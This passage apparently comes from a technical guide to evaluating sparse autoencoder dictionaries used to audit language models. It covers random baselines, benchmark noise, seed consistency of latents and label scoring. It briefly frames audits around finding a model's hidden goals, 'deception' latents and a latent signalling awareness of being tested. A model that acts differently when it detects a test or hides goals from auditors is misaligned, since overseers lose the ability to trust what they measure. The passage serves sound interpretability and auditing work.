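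The features in this test occurred independently of each other, and Korznikov and colleagues argue that realistic correlations would only make recovery harder. But the test may be harsher than real conditions in another way, because its active features interfere with each other more. With 20 active directions in a 100-dimensional space, the other 19 typically shift the reading of any one feature by nearly half of that feature's strength. With 160 active directions in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions, the shift would be about a quarter.

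*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is a larger artificial test whose features are correlated and arranged in hierarchies. Korznikov and colleagues also ran their four types of SAE on it. TopK with 20 active latents and BatchTopK with 100 had almost the same explained variance (0.897 and 0.891), but the average similarity between each true feature and its nearest latent was 0.64 for TopK and 0.49 for BatchTopK. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose latents one at a time to fit what the earlier ones left unexplained, reconstruct better without learning the true features.

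Other settings gave better results. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) trained 35 SAEs of five types on the same artificial data with the recommended settings. On a stricter measure, which pairs each latent with a different feature, their average similarity ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. SAEs can therefore learn many true directions, but the explained variance on a model card doesn't show whether a particular SAE has done so.

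### Dictionaries with frozen random parts

Nobody has a list of the true features of a real model, so Korznikov and colleagues used random baselines there. An SAE's encoder decides which latents are active, and its decoder holds their directions. They trained three handicapped versions of each SAE:

- The Frozen Decoder has random directions that never change. Only the encoder learns.
- The Soft-Frozen Decoder starts with random directions and can adjust them, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point.
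- The Frozen Encoder responds to random patterns that never change. The thresholds and the decoder's directions still learn.

The main experiments used layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, dictionaries of 73,728 latents and 500 million training tokens. Besides explained variance, the researchers computed three scores. The label score measures how well a language model can predict from a latent's label which passages activate it. The probing score measures how accurately the single best latent sorts texts by properties such as language, sentiment or profession, where guessing gives 0.5. For the editing score, the tester copies latent values from "Tokyo" to "Paris" and checks whether the model now places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken there.

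Korznikov and colleagues report near-ties on all three. The baselines reached 0.87 against 0.90 for labels, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing. These are the averages over three runs for BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160:

| Version | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-Frozen Decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
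| Frozen Decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen Encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The reported near-ties compare the trained SAE with the best baseline for each score, and no single baseline comes close on every score. The Frozen Decoder nearly matches the trained SAE on probing but falls well behind on editing, while the Soft-Frozen Decoder does the opposite.

The Soft-Frozen Decoder also has more freedom than its name suggests. Its minimum cosine similarity of 0.8 lets a direction turn up to 37 degrees from its random start. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any given feature, so a latent can combine 0.8 of its random start with 0.6 of a real feature and stay within the limit. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that a random direction has practically no chance of starting with a similarity of at least 0.8 to a given feature, but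 a latent that reaches 0.6 has still learned something about that feature. When they raised the minimum to 0.95, which allows a similarity to the feature of only about 0.31, the editing score was still 0.681. The near-tie on editing therefore doesn't depend entirely on the looser limit.

Both decoder baselines have a fully trained encoder, which helps explain their high label scores. A label describes what activates a latent, and the encoder determines that. The Soft-Frozen version of BatchTopK scored 0.88. When the researchers froze the encoder instead, only about 30% of the latents scored above 0.7. The label score therefore does reflect learning in the encoder, which is the part of the SAE it measures.

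The editing score has a misleading scale. It averages how often the edit changes the intended fact and how often it leaves other facts alone, so an edit that did nothing would score about 0.5. On Llama-3-8B, one Frozen Decoder failed completely, with an explained variance of zero and probing at chance. Its editing score was 0.485, compared with 0.527 for the fully trained SAE. This near-tie is very weak evidence about either dictionary. On Gemma, the Frozen Decoder's 0.554 is also not far above 0.5.

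Across two models and three layers, the fully trained SAEs significantly outperformed frozen ones in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing, and 20 of 30 for editing. With only three runs each, a real difference in the remaining comparisons could easily have gone undetected.

Korznikov and colleagues call their findings a critique of evaluation methods and "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm", which seems right. If a dictionary scores 0.72 on probing and a version with random directions scores 0.69, the 0.72 is poor evidence that the dictionary's directions are correct, though they may still be.

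### Dictionaries trained on models that have learned nothing

Another random baseline is an SAE trained in the usual way on a model with random weights. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on randomized copies of those models. For each SAE, they had a language model label 100 latents, then scored the labels. In many settings, especially with the larger models, the labels for the randomized copies scored about as well as those for the trained models. Explained variance was often similar too.

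As a negative control, they also fed the trained model fresh random noise in place of each token's usual starting vector, so the same word got a different vector each time it appeared. Label scores then dropped almost to chance.

This control suggests why the random copies did so well. A random model still gives each word the same starting vector every time and applies the same computation to it. An SAE can therefore learn a latent that is active on the word "bank", and the label "the word 'bank'" will be accurate, but it describes the text rather than anything the model has learned. Heap and colleagues found support for this when they measured how many different tokens activated each latent. In the random copies, most latents responded to one or a few tokens at every layer. In the trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider range, as expected if they represent more abstract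 concepts.

In the same way, an auditor could find a latent labelled "deception" in a model with no concept of deception.

The result has limits, some of which Heap and colleagues point out. The gap between trained and random models was larger for small models, and earlier work on one-layer models and on chess-playing models found that SAEs did clearly better on the trained ones. Adam Karvonen, who co-led SAEBench, accepted the result but thought the labelling method explained part of it, according to a reply in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*. Agreement across seeds may better distinguish trained from random models. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports high label scores for SAEs on a random GPT-2, but their latents did not reappear when the researchers retrained the SAEs with another seed.

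Christopher Potts of Stanford University also suggests testing on unfamiliar kinds of examples, in his notes to *Methodological disaster zone*, a satirical song about interpretability methods. His group has long compared its own methods with random baselines. In its experience, structure found in a random network doesn't carry over to new kinds of examples, so he considers this test the best defence against being misled by such structure.

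### SAEBench

Researchers usually compare SAEs with SAEBench, a set of tests that started as a trial version in December 2024. Version 1.0 followed in March 2025 and added evaluations that changed some of the earlier findings, according to Neuronpedia's *SAEBench* (2024), which lets visitors compare more than 200 SAEs. Running the full set on a small dictionary takes about two hours on one graphics card, plus three hours of preparation.

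The suite includes the label, probing and editing scores that Korznikov and colleagues used. There are two versions of the probing test, an original with five datasets and a later one called sae-probes with 113. Two more tests involve switching latents off:

- For spurious correlation removal (SCR), the tester trains a classifier on biased examples, such as a set in which all the doctors are men. The tester then switches off the latents most closely tied to gender and measures how much of the bias disappears.
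- For targeted probe perturbation (TPP), the tester trains one classifier per profession and switches off the latents that matter most to one of them. That classifier should get worse and the others shouldn't.

The standard setting for both is to switch off 10 latents, but the suite also reports results for up to 500.

Chanin audited these tests in May 2026. *SAEBench* (2025) credits him with helping to write the suite's test for feature absorption. He checked whether a test gives the same score when repeated, whether its scores agree with known answers on artificial data, and whether its scores distinguish between SAEs as they train.

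### The smallest difference worth believing

For the first check, Chanin scored one published Gemma Scope dictionary five times, changing only the evaluation seed, so any variation between the scores is noise. The dictionary has about 65,000 latents and takes activations from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B as input.

| Test | Average score | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
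| sae-probes, 5 latents | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Original probing, 5 latents | 0.852 | 0.003 | 0.012 |
| Original probing, 1 latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| Labels | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| Editing (combined score) | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| SCR, 10 latents off | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| SCR, 500 latents off | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 |
| TPP, 50 latents off | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

The last column gives how far apart two dictionaries' scores must be for 95% confidence that the dictionaries differ, when each is scored once. If one score has a standard deviation of s, the difference between two has a standard deviation of √2 × s. Chanin estimated s from only five runs, so the multiplier is 2.78 instead of the usual 1.96, which gives a threshold of 2.78 × √2 × s = 3.93s.

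Suppose an auditor is choosing between this dictionary and a smaller one with about 16,000 latents for the same layer, scores each once, and gets the averages that Chanin found. On original probing with one latent, the smaller dictionary scores 0.756 and the larger 0.722. The difference of 0.034 is below the threshold of 3.93 × 0.009 = 0.035, so the auditor can't conclude that the smaller one is better. On labels, the larger dictionary scores 0.839 and the smaller 0.820, and the difference of 0.019 exceeds the threshold of 0.016.

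More runs would settle the probing question. If the auditor scores each dictionary three times and compares the averages, Chanin's formula gives a threshold of 2.27s, or 0.020, and the lead of 0.034 counts. (His text gives 1.6s for three runs, but that doesn't follow from the formula.)

This threshold covers only the noise in scoring, so two dictionaries trained the same way with different seeds could differ by more. The threshold also can't show that a higher score means a better dictionary, because a test can give repeatable scores and still measure the wrong property.

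### SCR and TPP

Chanin concludes that people should stop using SCR and TPP to judge SAEs. On artificial data, he ranked his 35 SAEs by each test and by how well they had learned the features. He compared each test's ranking with the true one using a rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. Original-style probing did reasonably well, with correlations between 0.48 and 0.87 on the features the SAEs had room to learn. TPP's correlation was about zero at its standard setting.

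SCR's correlation with SAE quality was 0.65 with 10 latents switched off but −0.64 with 500, so at the higher setting it tended to score worse SAEs higher. Chanin also used SCR to score a perfect dictionary built from the true features. Even at the standard setting, 11 of the 35 trained SAEs scored higher than that dictionary.

On real activations, both scores fell during training when the tester switched off 500 latents. If the scores were accurate, this would mean that training makes an SAE worse. At the standard setting, SCR fell for two of the four SAEs. The evidence against SCR is weaker at that setting, since its correlation of 0.65 is about as good as some of the probing results. But the correlation varied from 0.90 to −0.10 when Chanin changed the artificial data, although each of those figures comes from only five SAEs.

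He also ran a shortened version of the suite on two deliberately broken dictionaries, averaging three runs. One had its decoder directions shuffled among the latents, so each latent was active at the right times but had the wrong direction. The other was untrained, with a threshold chosen to give the same L0.

| Test | Published dictionary | Shuffled directions | Untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original probing | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
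| sae-probes | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
| Labels | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| Editing | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |
| SCR | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| TPP | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

The probing and label tests could not detect the shuffled directions because they never use the decoder. This is consistent with the high label scores of the frozen-decoder baselines. SCR did detect the fault, so dropping it means the editing test has to detect such faults instead. TPP also fell, but by less than Chanin's threshold. The untrained dictionary still scored 0.745 on sae-probes, so someone who saw only that score might think the dictionary was weak but usable.

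### Seven of 34 measures

Dictionary makers often compare SAEs that differ in one setting. To see whether SAEBench can help with such choices, Chanin trained four slightly different Matryoshka SAEs, each with three seeds, and scored them repeatedly during training. For each of 34 measures, he calculated how much of the variation came from the setting, how much from the seed, and how much from when in training the SAE was scored.

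The setting accounted for more than 20% of the variation in only seven measures, a level that noise alone reaches less than once in a thousand tries. Four were basic measures, such as explained variance and the share of latents that are ever active. The other three were sae-probes with one latent, sae-probes with five, and the combined editing score. For the original probing measure with one latent, the setting accounted for 5% of the variation and the training seed for 71%.

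Reconstruction measures thus separate similar dictionaries most clearly, but the artificial tests show that good reconstruction is poor evidence that a dictionary has found the right features. SAEBench's tests agreed with each other more when Chanin compared SAEs of very different types (average rank correlation 0.44) than when the comparison was among the four similar SAEs (0.08). SAEBench can help an auditor reject a bad dictionary, but it is much less useful for choosing between two good ones.

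SAEBench doesn't seem to have changed in response to the audit. The project added sae-probes before the audit. Version 0.6.0, described on the package page *SAE Bench*, also came out before it and still includes SCR and TPP, and there is no sign of a later version that removes them. An auditor who sees a SAEBench result should therefore ask which tests it comes from.

### Comparison with simple probes

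An auditor may be able to use a *supervised probe* instead of a dictionary. A supervised probe is a small classifier trained on a model's raw activations, using examples that people have already sorted into classes. It takes seconds to train.

Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues compared such probes with ones that read SAE latents, on 113 datasets and mainly with Gemma-2-9B. According to their post *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, the SAE probes used the 16 or 128 latents that differed most between the two classes, while five ordinary methods, including logistic regression, used the raw activations. The researchers chose conditions in which a dictionary of meaningful concepts ought to help: few examples, very unequal classes, mislabeled examples, and test data unlike the training data. Adding SAE probes as an option alongside the ordinary methods did not consistently improve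 results.

The first version of this work was more favourable to SAEs, and the researchers describe the final results as "substantially more negative". They also observe that newer SAEs reconstruct activations better than older ones but are no better for probing.

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a similar failure in recognizing harmful intent in users' requests, a task closer to safety. Simple linear probes worked on unfamiliar kinds of requests, but SAE-based probes did worse. This was one of several disappointing results that led the team to give SAEs a lower priority.

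The main reply is that probes and dictionaries serve different purposes. A probe needs examples of what it is meant to find, and an auditor who suspects a hidden goal but doesn't know what it is can't supply them. A dictionary can suggest possibilities without such examples. This is a good reason to use SAEs to generate leads, but not to rely on them to show that a feature is absent. As Potts points out, a dictionary has a fixed size, while the number of possible concepts is practically unlimited.

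A second reply concerns the labels. On AxBench, a 2025 benchmark that Potts helped make, SAEs were worse than simple methods at steering, which means pushing a model's activations in some direction to change what it writes. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) attributes this to the way the benchmark's makers picked latents, which relied on Neuronpedia's labels. With a different labelling method, the same kind of dictionary performed about as well as LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes little compute and had been one of the stronger methods. If so, some of the poor results for dictionaries were caused by the labels, and an auditor who uses Neuronpedia's labels will have the same problem even with a good dictionary.

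Neither reply removes the need to compare the dictionary with a probe. An auditor who can write 50 examples of the behaviour can train a probe with almost no further effort, and a disagreement between the probe and the dictionary is worth investigating.

### Noise floors in an audit

Auditors can apply the same kind of control to their own findings. In *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026), researchers planted quirks, such as a fondness for Italian food, in small Gemma 3 chat models. They used a Gemma Scope 2 dictionary and Neuronpedia's labels to look for latents that had changed, and measured the share whose labels related to the quirk. They also estimated a noise floor, a level that chance alone would exceed only 5% of the time.

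Only one of the twelve model variants cleared its floor, with a share of 0.062 against a floor of 0.057. The best Italian-food model had a higher share, 0.070, but its floor was 0.075. Without the floors, both would have looked like modest successes. The one success is also doubtful, because if the twelve tests were independent, there would be a 46% chance of at least one false positive at the 5% level. The researchers left the SAE results out of their main findings. They note that these results apply to one dictionary of 16,000 latents on models with a billion parameters.

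### A minimum set of controls

Korznikov and colleagues recommend that anyone proposing a new type of SAE train all three frozen baselines on the same data, repeat the runs with several seeds, and read the results one measure at a time instead of combining them into a pass or fail. For a dictionary that auditors will rely on, the evidence supports a somewhat longer list:

| Control | Who can run it | Error it catches |
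|---|---|---|
| The same SAE with a frozen random decoder, and with a frozen random encoder | Maker | Scores that don't depend on having learned the directions, or on having learned when latents should be active |
| The same SAE trained on a copy of the model with random weights | Maker | Latents that track words in the text and reflect nothing the model learned |
| The same training method on artificial data with common and rare features | Maker | A method that reconstructs well but misses most features |
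| An untrained dictionary with the same L0 | Maker or auditor | A score that looks good but is close to the floor |
| The published dictionary with its directions shuffled | Maker or auditor | A test that ignores the decoder |
| At least three scoring runs | Maker or auditor | Differences that are only noise |
| A simple probe on raw activations, tested on unfamiliar examples | Auditor | A concept that the model represents and the dictionary lacks |
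| A noise floor for the audit's own measure | Auditor | A finding that chance would often produce |

A maker doesn't need to run the controls that require training new SAEs for every file. Korznikov and colleagues took about 12 hours to train each SAE on one A100 processor, so the two frozen versions and the random-weight version would take about 36 hours for a dictionary of that size. For a release as large as Gemma Scope 2, the maker could reasonably run them on one SAE at an early, a middle and a late layer of each model. If the maker hasn't published any controls, an auditor can still shuffle the directions, score an untrained dictionary and train a probe, because these need only the dictionary's files and the model.

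## Testing whether features recur across training runs

Another way to test a dictionary is to train a second one on the same model and text, with all the same settings except the training seed. If a latent captures something the model represents, a similar latent should appear in the second dictionary. Often none does, even though both dictionaries reconstruct activations about equally well.

### How two equally good dictionaries can differ

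One reason features may not recur is that the dictionary is too small to hold them all. Suppose a model represents 1,000 equally common features and a dictionary has space for 500. If each run learns a random 500, dictionaries from two runs will explain the same share of the variance, but on average only half the latents in one will have a counterpart in the other.

Geometry can have the same effect. Suppose some activations are spread evenly around a circle. Three latents pointing 120 degrees apart can reconstruct every point on it exactly, with at most two active at a time. Rotating all three by 60 degrees leaves the reconstruction exact and the training loss unchanged, so which set the SAE learns depends on its random starting point. But each rotated latent is 60 degrees from its nearest neighbour in the original set, a cosine similarity of only 0.5.

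If an auditor relies on a single dictionary, a latent in it may reflect how that run happened to divide up the activations, or the dictionary may lack a latent for a dangerous feature that another run would have produced. If 40% of runs produce a latent for the feature, a single dictionary misses it 60% of the time, while five independent dictionaries all miss it about 8% of the time.

### Matching the latents

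Latent 17 in one dictionary has no connection with latent 17 in another, so the tester has to match them up. The usual method is to compute the cosine similarity between every direction in one dictionary and every direction in the other, then find the one-to-one pairing with the highest total. For two dictionaries with three latents each, the similarities might be:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
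| A1 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| A2 | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| A3 | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.40 |

A2 and A3 are both closest to B2, but only one of them can be paired with it. The best pairing is A1 with B1, A2 with B3 and A3 with B2, for a total similarity of 2.47. All three pairs count as matched at the usual threshold of 0.7, but only two do at 0.75.

Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, use a stricter rule. They match features by encoder direction and, separately, by decoder direction, and count a pair only if it appears in both matchings and both similarities are at least 0.7.

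Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, prefer the average similarity of the matched pairs, which is 0.82 in the example, and want researchers to report it routinely alongside reconstruction and sparsity. The conference version, *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026), adds that this matters especially for SAEs that other people will reuse. Matching two dictionaries of 65,536 latents took the team a few hours on an ordinary processor, so most of the computation is in training the second SAE.

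### What chance would produce

An average similarity means little without a chance level, because a large dictionary contains something fairly close to almost any direction. The cosine similarity of two random directions in d dimensions varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√d. The largest of m such values is roughly √(2 ln m) standard deviations above zero, so the best chance match is about

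√(2 ln(m) / d)

The formula gives 0.10 for 65,000 directions in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B, and 0.40 for 3,200 directions in 100 dimensions, the size of Korznikov and colleagues' artificial test. Both figures are slightly high, and the true averages are nearer 0.09 and 0.35. An average similarity of 0.4 would therefore be impressive for Gemma-2-2B but almost worthless as evidence in the artificial test.

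Song and colleagues trained SAEs on artificial data with 16 known features in eight dimensions. TopK SAEs scored 0.97 against the true features, and standard SAEs scored 0.63. But 16 random directions in a space that small would score roughly 0.6, so the standard SAEs did barely better than chance.

Liu's *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* reports similarities as multiples of chance. SAEs on a small arithmetic model had a similarity of 0.73, or 2.44 times chance, and SAEs on Pythia-410M reached 4.3 to 4.7 times chance. These multiples are hard to compare. Chance for the arithmetic model was about 0.30, so even two identical dictionaries would have scored only 3.3 times chance. Makers should publish the score and the chance level separately.

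Random directions almost never reach 0.7 in spaces of this size, so almost no latents would pass that threshold by chance. The share that pass can still be misleading if the two runs had a common starting point. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every SAE in the first Gemma Scope release started from the same seed, and they suspect that another group's success in matching latents between neighbouring layers depended on this. *Aligned Training* (2026) also attributes the reported stability of archetypal SAEs, which are designed to give repeatable dictionaries, to shared starting values. Stocks of the MDA-MB-435 cell line likewise agreed because they had a common origin. Agreement between a chat-model SAE in Gemma Scope 2 and the pretrained-model SAE it started from is therefore not independent evidence for a latent.

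### How much recurs

Paulo and Belrose found that only 30% of latents matched between two SAEs with 131,000 latents each, trained on an MLP in Llama 3 8B. For SAEs with 32,768 latents on Pythia-160M, the share was 42%. The SAEs in each pair were trained on the same text in the same order. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in one run had no match in the other eight.

Many unmatched latents had poor labels, but some had very good ones. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865. Its assigned counterpart in the other run had a similarity of only 0.10 to it and a vague label about characters inside longer words. An auditor using the dictionary from that run might never have learned that the model represents these abbreviations.

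Song and colleagues are more optimistic, reporting an average similarity of about 0.80 for TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M. This doesn't really contradict Paulo and Belrose, who reported the share of features above a strict threshold. The dictionaries were also half the size, and Paulo and Belrose found that smaller dictionaries agree more. Song and colleagues also tried various settings for each type of SAE and kept the ones with the highest agreement, so a dictionary tuned for reconstruction would probably score lower.

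Their results also depend heavily on how often a latent is active:

| Activations per million tokens | Latents | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 2.4 | 127 | 0.51 |
| 2.4 to 54 | 2,542 | 0.74 |
| 54 to 1,200 | 10,013 | 0.84 |
| 1,200 to 26,700 | 3,548 | 0.89 |
| 26,700 to 592,000 | 33 | 0.96 |

This is a problem for auditors looking for rare features. But frequency only roughly predicts whether a latent will recur across training runs, since Paulo and Belrose also found unmatched latents that were active very often.

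### Reconstruction settles before the latents do

A dictionary's reconstruction error can level off long before its latents recur across training runs. In Liu's arithmetic model, reconstruction error stopped improving after about 20 passes through the data, while agreement between seeds kept rising for more than 1,000 passes. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* reports short training runs in which reconstruction appeared to have converged but the similarity between dictionaries was within 1.5% of chance.

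Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues tested this on larger models in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (October 2026). They trained SAEs on 5, 25 or 50 million tokens and compared each with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. On Gemma-2-2B, reconstruction was fairly close to the reference at 5 million tokens and very close at 25 and 50 million. But with BatchTopK SAEs, only 2% of latents strictly matched the reference at 5 million tokens, and 29% at 50 million. Probing scores barely changed with the amount of data, and label scores were sometimes better with less data.

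Any two runs would differ somewhat, which may explain part of the gap at 50 million tokens. But the rise from 2% to 29% shows that a maker could save most of the training cost, publish respectable scores and give auditors a dictionary in which most latents would change with more data.

### Stable and unstable latents

An auditor who cares about one latent needs to know how often that latent recurs, not the average across latents. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* compared 96 SAEs trained on layer 7 of GPT-2 that differed only in their starting values. For each of the 16,384 latents in one SAE, it counted how many of the other 95 SAEs had a direction with a similarity of at least 0.7 to that latent. It called a latent stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. About 52% of latents were stable and 10% were unstable. Even with 10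 billion training tokens, about 8% remained unstable.

The unstable latents mostly responded to surface details. The word "substring" occurred in 39% of their labels, compared with 11% for stable latents. The researchers also switched off some stable latents, then four times as many unstable ones because the unstable ones were active less often. Switching off the unstable latents barely changed the explained variance and raised the model's loss only modestly, while switching off the stable ones made both much worse.

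However, the directions of the unstable latents were concentrated in a smaller part of the activation space than those of stable latents, and that part was much the same in every run, so the unstable latents were not just noise. The SAEs apparently found the same region but divided it differently, as in the circle example. To check that this could happen, the researchers made artificial data in 32 dimensions with 80 ordinary features and 20 more that all lay in one plane. The SAEs found the 80 ordinary features in nearly every run, but latents for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

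This plausibly explains many unstable latents, though the researchers don't claim it explains all of them. So when a latent has no counterpart, an auditor can check whether a group of latents in the second dictionary carries the same information.

Unstable latents had a small effect, but the researchers measured it on ordinary text, where a latent that matters only after a rare trigger would barely affect the result. An auditor should therefore not discard unstable latents.

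### Whether matched latents do the same thing

Two latents can point in nearly the same direction but be active on different inputs. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) tested whether removing a latent changes the model in the same way as removing its match. The models were DINOv2 and SigLIP, which process images.

Li trained five SAEs in each of three settings and sampled 128 latents from each SAE. For every latent, Li subtracted its contribution from the activations, ran the remaining layers and recorded how the output changed. Li then did the same with the latent's match in another SAE. A pair passed if the difference between the two changes was at most half the size of the first change.

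| Setting | Pairs that passed, of 2,560 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 304 | 12% |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 1,057 | 41% |
| DINOv2, layer 11, half as many latents | 1,790 | 70% |

None of the pairs passed when the second SAE had random decoder directions, or when Li shuffled the matches among trained latents, so a pass is unlikely to result from chance matching. But at layer 6 of DINOv2, 208 of the 512 pairs with both similarities above 0.7 still failed.

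A cheaper check predicts most of these outcomes. It compares what the two latents add to the activations at the layer where the SAEs sit:

error = 1 + r² − 2rcρ

Here c is the cosine similarity of the directions, ρ measures how well the latents' strengths agree across inputs, and r is the ratio of their overall strengths. Suppose the directions are close (c = 0.95) and the overall strengths are equal (r = 1), but the latents are often active on different inputs (ρ = 0.6). The error is then 2 − 1.14 = 0.86, far above Li's limit of 0.25. This check's prediction was wrong for 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting. At layer 6, the check took about a hundredth of a second per pair, compared with about one second for the full test.

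The 12% and 70% figures can't be assumed to apply to language models, but the method would work on them. An auditor who claims that a latent caused a behaviour could run the method on that latent.

### Is there a right dictionary to find?

Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a useful way of dividing up activations, not a complete list of the features the model uses. On this view no dictionary is uniquely right, and an auditor shouldn't conclude that a model lacks a feature just because the dictionary has no latent for it.

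The other view is that a correct dictionary exists and each SAE recovers its more common features. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) give this view a mathematical basis in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They assume that every activation is an exact sum of a few "atomic" features, and that these features occur in varied enough combinations. They prove that any smaller dictionary that also describes the activations exactly must sometimes use at least twice as many latents at once. Under further conditions, an SAE too small for all the atomic features should learn the most common ones, and larger SAEs should keep those and add rarer ones.

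The tests used two embedding models, which turn a text into a single list of numbers for uses such as search. About 70% of the features in dictionaries of 4,096 latents had matches in dictionaries of all five larger sizes, up to 131,072 latents. Between 26% and 59% of features matched across dictionaries trained on different kinds of text.

The low shares in very large dictionaries don't refute this theory, because a dictionary with a lower share of repeatable latents can still have more of them. Thirty percent of 131,000 latents is about 39,000, while 42% of 32,768 is about 14,000. These figures come from different models, so they don't show that the number of repeatable latents grows with dictionary size.

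The evidence suggests that both views are partly right. Common features recur well enough for an auditor to use them with some confidence, but some regions of activation space seem to have no preferred division into latents. For rare features, the practical advice is the same under either view, because a single dictionary may lack them.

A latent can also recur and still be wrong. The pressure towards feature absorption, as in the earlier "lying" example, applies in every run, so the same error could appear in every run. Song and colleagues also warn that consistency does not replace checking whether an explanation is faithful to the model.

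### Making dictionaries more repeatable

Dictionary makers can increase agreement between training runs. In the GPT-2 study, researchers pooled the latents from several runs, removed near-duplicates, kept the latents that reappeared most often and briefly trained the resulting dictionary. It explained about as much variance as an ordinary one and had far fewer unstable latents. Choosing latents this way could remove rare features that only some runs had found, so an auditor looking for those features should also ask for the rest of the pool.

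Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, added a penalty on large weights when training TopK SAEs on Pythia-70M. The share of live latents that strictly matched across three seeds rose from under 2% to about 35%. But in the setting they examined most closely, only 1,699 of 16,384 latents stayed live, so the number of matched latents rose from at most about 330 to roughly 600. Reporting only the percentage therefore makes the improvement look much larger than it was.

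### What an auditor can ask for

The maker should supply at least a few dictionaries trained with different seeds and report how many of the other runs each latent reappeared in. Four extra runs would be enough to sort latents roughly by how often they recur. A latent that reappears in half of runs would appear in all four only 6% of the time, compared with 66% for one that reappears in 90% of runs. The maker should also state the rule used to match latents and whether the runs shared starting values or data order.

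The auditor should then repeat any important finding in a second dictionary. Suppose a latent labelled "this is a test" was active in 38 of 50 test conversations and 3 of 50 ordinary ones. The auditor first finds its counterpart in the second dictionary by comparing directions and activity on other text, then counts how often the counterpart is active in the same 100 conversations. Choosing whichever latent best separates the conversations would be a much weaker test, because some latents can separate them by chance. With five test conversations and five ordinary ones, a latent that is active in half of all conversations at random has a 1 in 1,024 chance of separating them perfectly, so about 256 of 262,000 such latents would be expected to do so.

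If the counterpart gives similar counts, the finding doesn't depend on one training run. If it is active about equally often in both kinds of conversation, the auditor should doubt the original label. If there is no counterpart, the finding may still be true, and the auditor can test it with a group of latents or a probe on the raw activations.

Few shared releases make it easy to test whether features recur across training runs. Gemma Scope 2 supplies extra seeds for only one width and sparsity setting of some variants. An auditor using any other setting can train a second SAE or compare dictionaries of different widths at the same layer. Peng and colleagues' results suggest that such dictionaries should share their common features. Training an SAE the size of Korznikov and colleagues' dictionaries takes about 12 hours, which is a short time if a safety claim depends on one latent.

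## Testing what a single feature means and does

A latent can recur in every training run and still have a label that doesn't describe it. To check the label, an auditor needs to know what does and doesn't activate the latent, and how it affects the model's output.

### From strongest examples to a label and a score

After one language model writes a label for a latent, a second model, called the judge, tests the label on new passages. *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2026) describes two such tests. In *detection* scoring, the judge decides whether anything in a passage activates the latent. In *fuzzing*, it decides whether one highlighted token activates the latent.

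Suppose the label is "units of measurement", and the judge sees five passages that activate the latent and five that don't. If it accepts four of the first five and rejects all of the second five, the label scores 90%.

The labelling model is often given mainly the passages with the strongest activations. These show what the latent responds to most but not where its response stops. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, describe a unit that activates on pictures of pets. The test set has six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. Someone who looks only at the three pictures that activate the unit sees an animal in each, so "animal" scores as well as "pet". Only the bear, the monkey and the flamingo, which don't activate the unit, show that "animal" is too broad.

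Labels for real latents have the same fault. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a hypothetical latent that activates on "Tom", but only after "Hello". A label that mentions only "Tom" could get a perfect score, because the test is unlikely to include other sentences about Tom. When the researchers checked labels against exact text patterns, about half were nearly perfect and the rest were too broad to varying degrees.

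A latent's meaning can also change with how strongly it activates. Paulo and Belrose gave a language model five passages that all activated the same latent, four very strongly and one very weakly. The model picked out the weak one 51% of the time, compared with 20% by guessing. A label based on the strongest examples may therefore not fit the weaker ones.

### The base-rate problem

A label can do well in a balanced test and still be almost useless on ordinary text. Suppose a label gives the right answer for 90% of active tokens and 90% of inactive ones, and the latent is active on 0.1% of all tokens. In a million tokens, the counts would be:

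| | Latent active | Latent inactive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label predicts activity | 900 | 99,900 | 100,800 |
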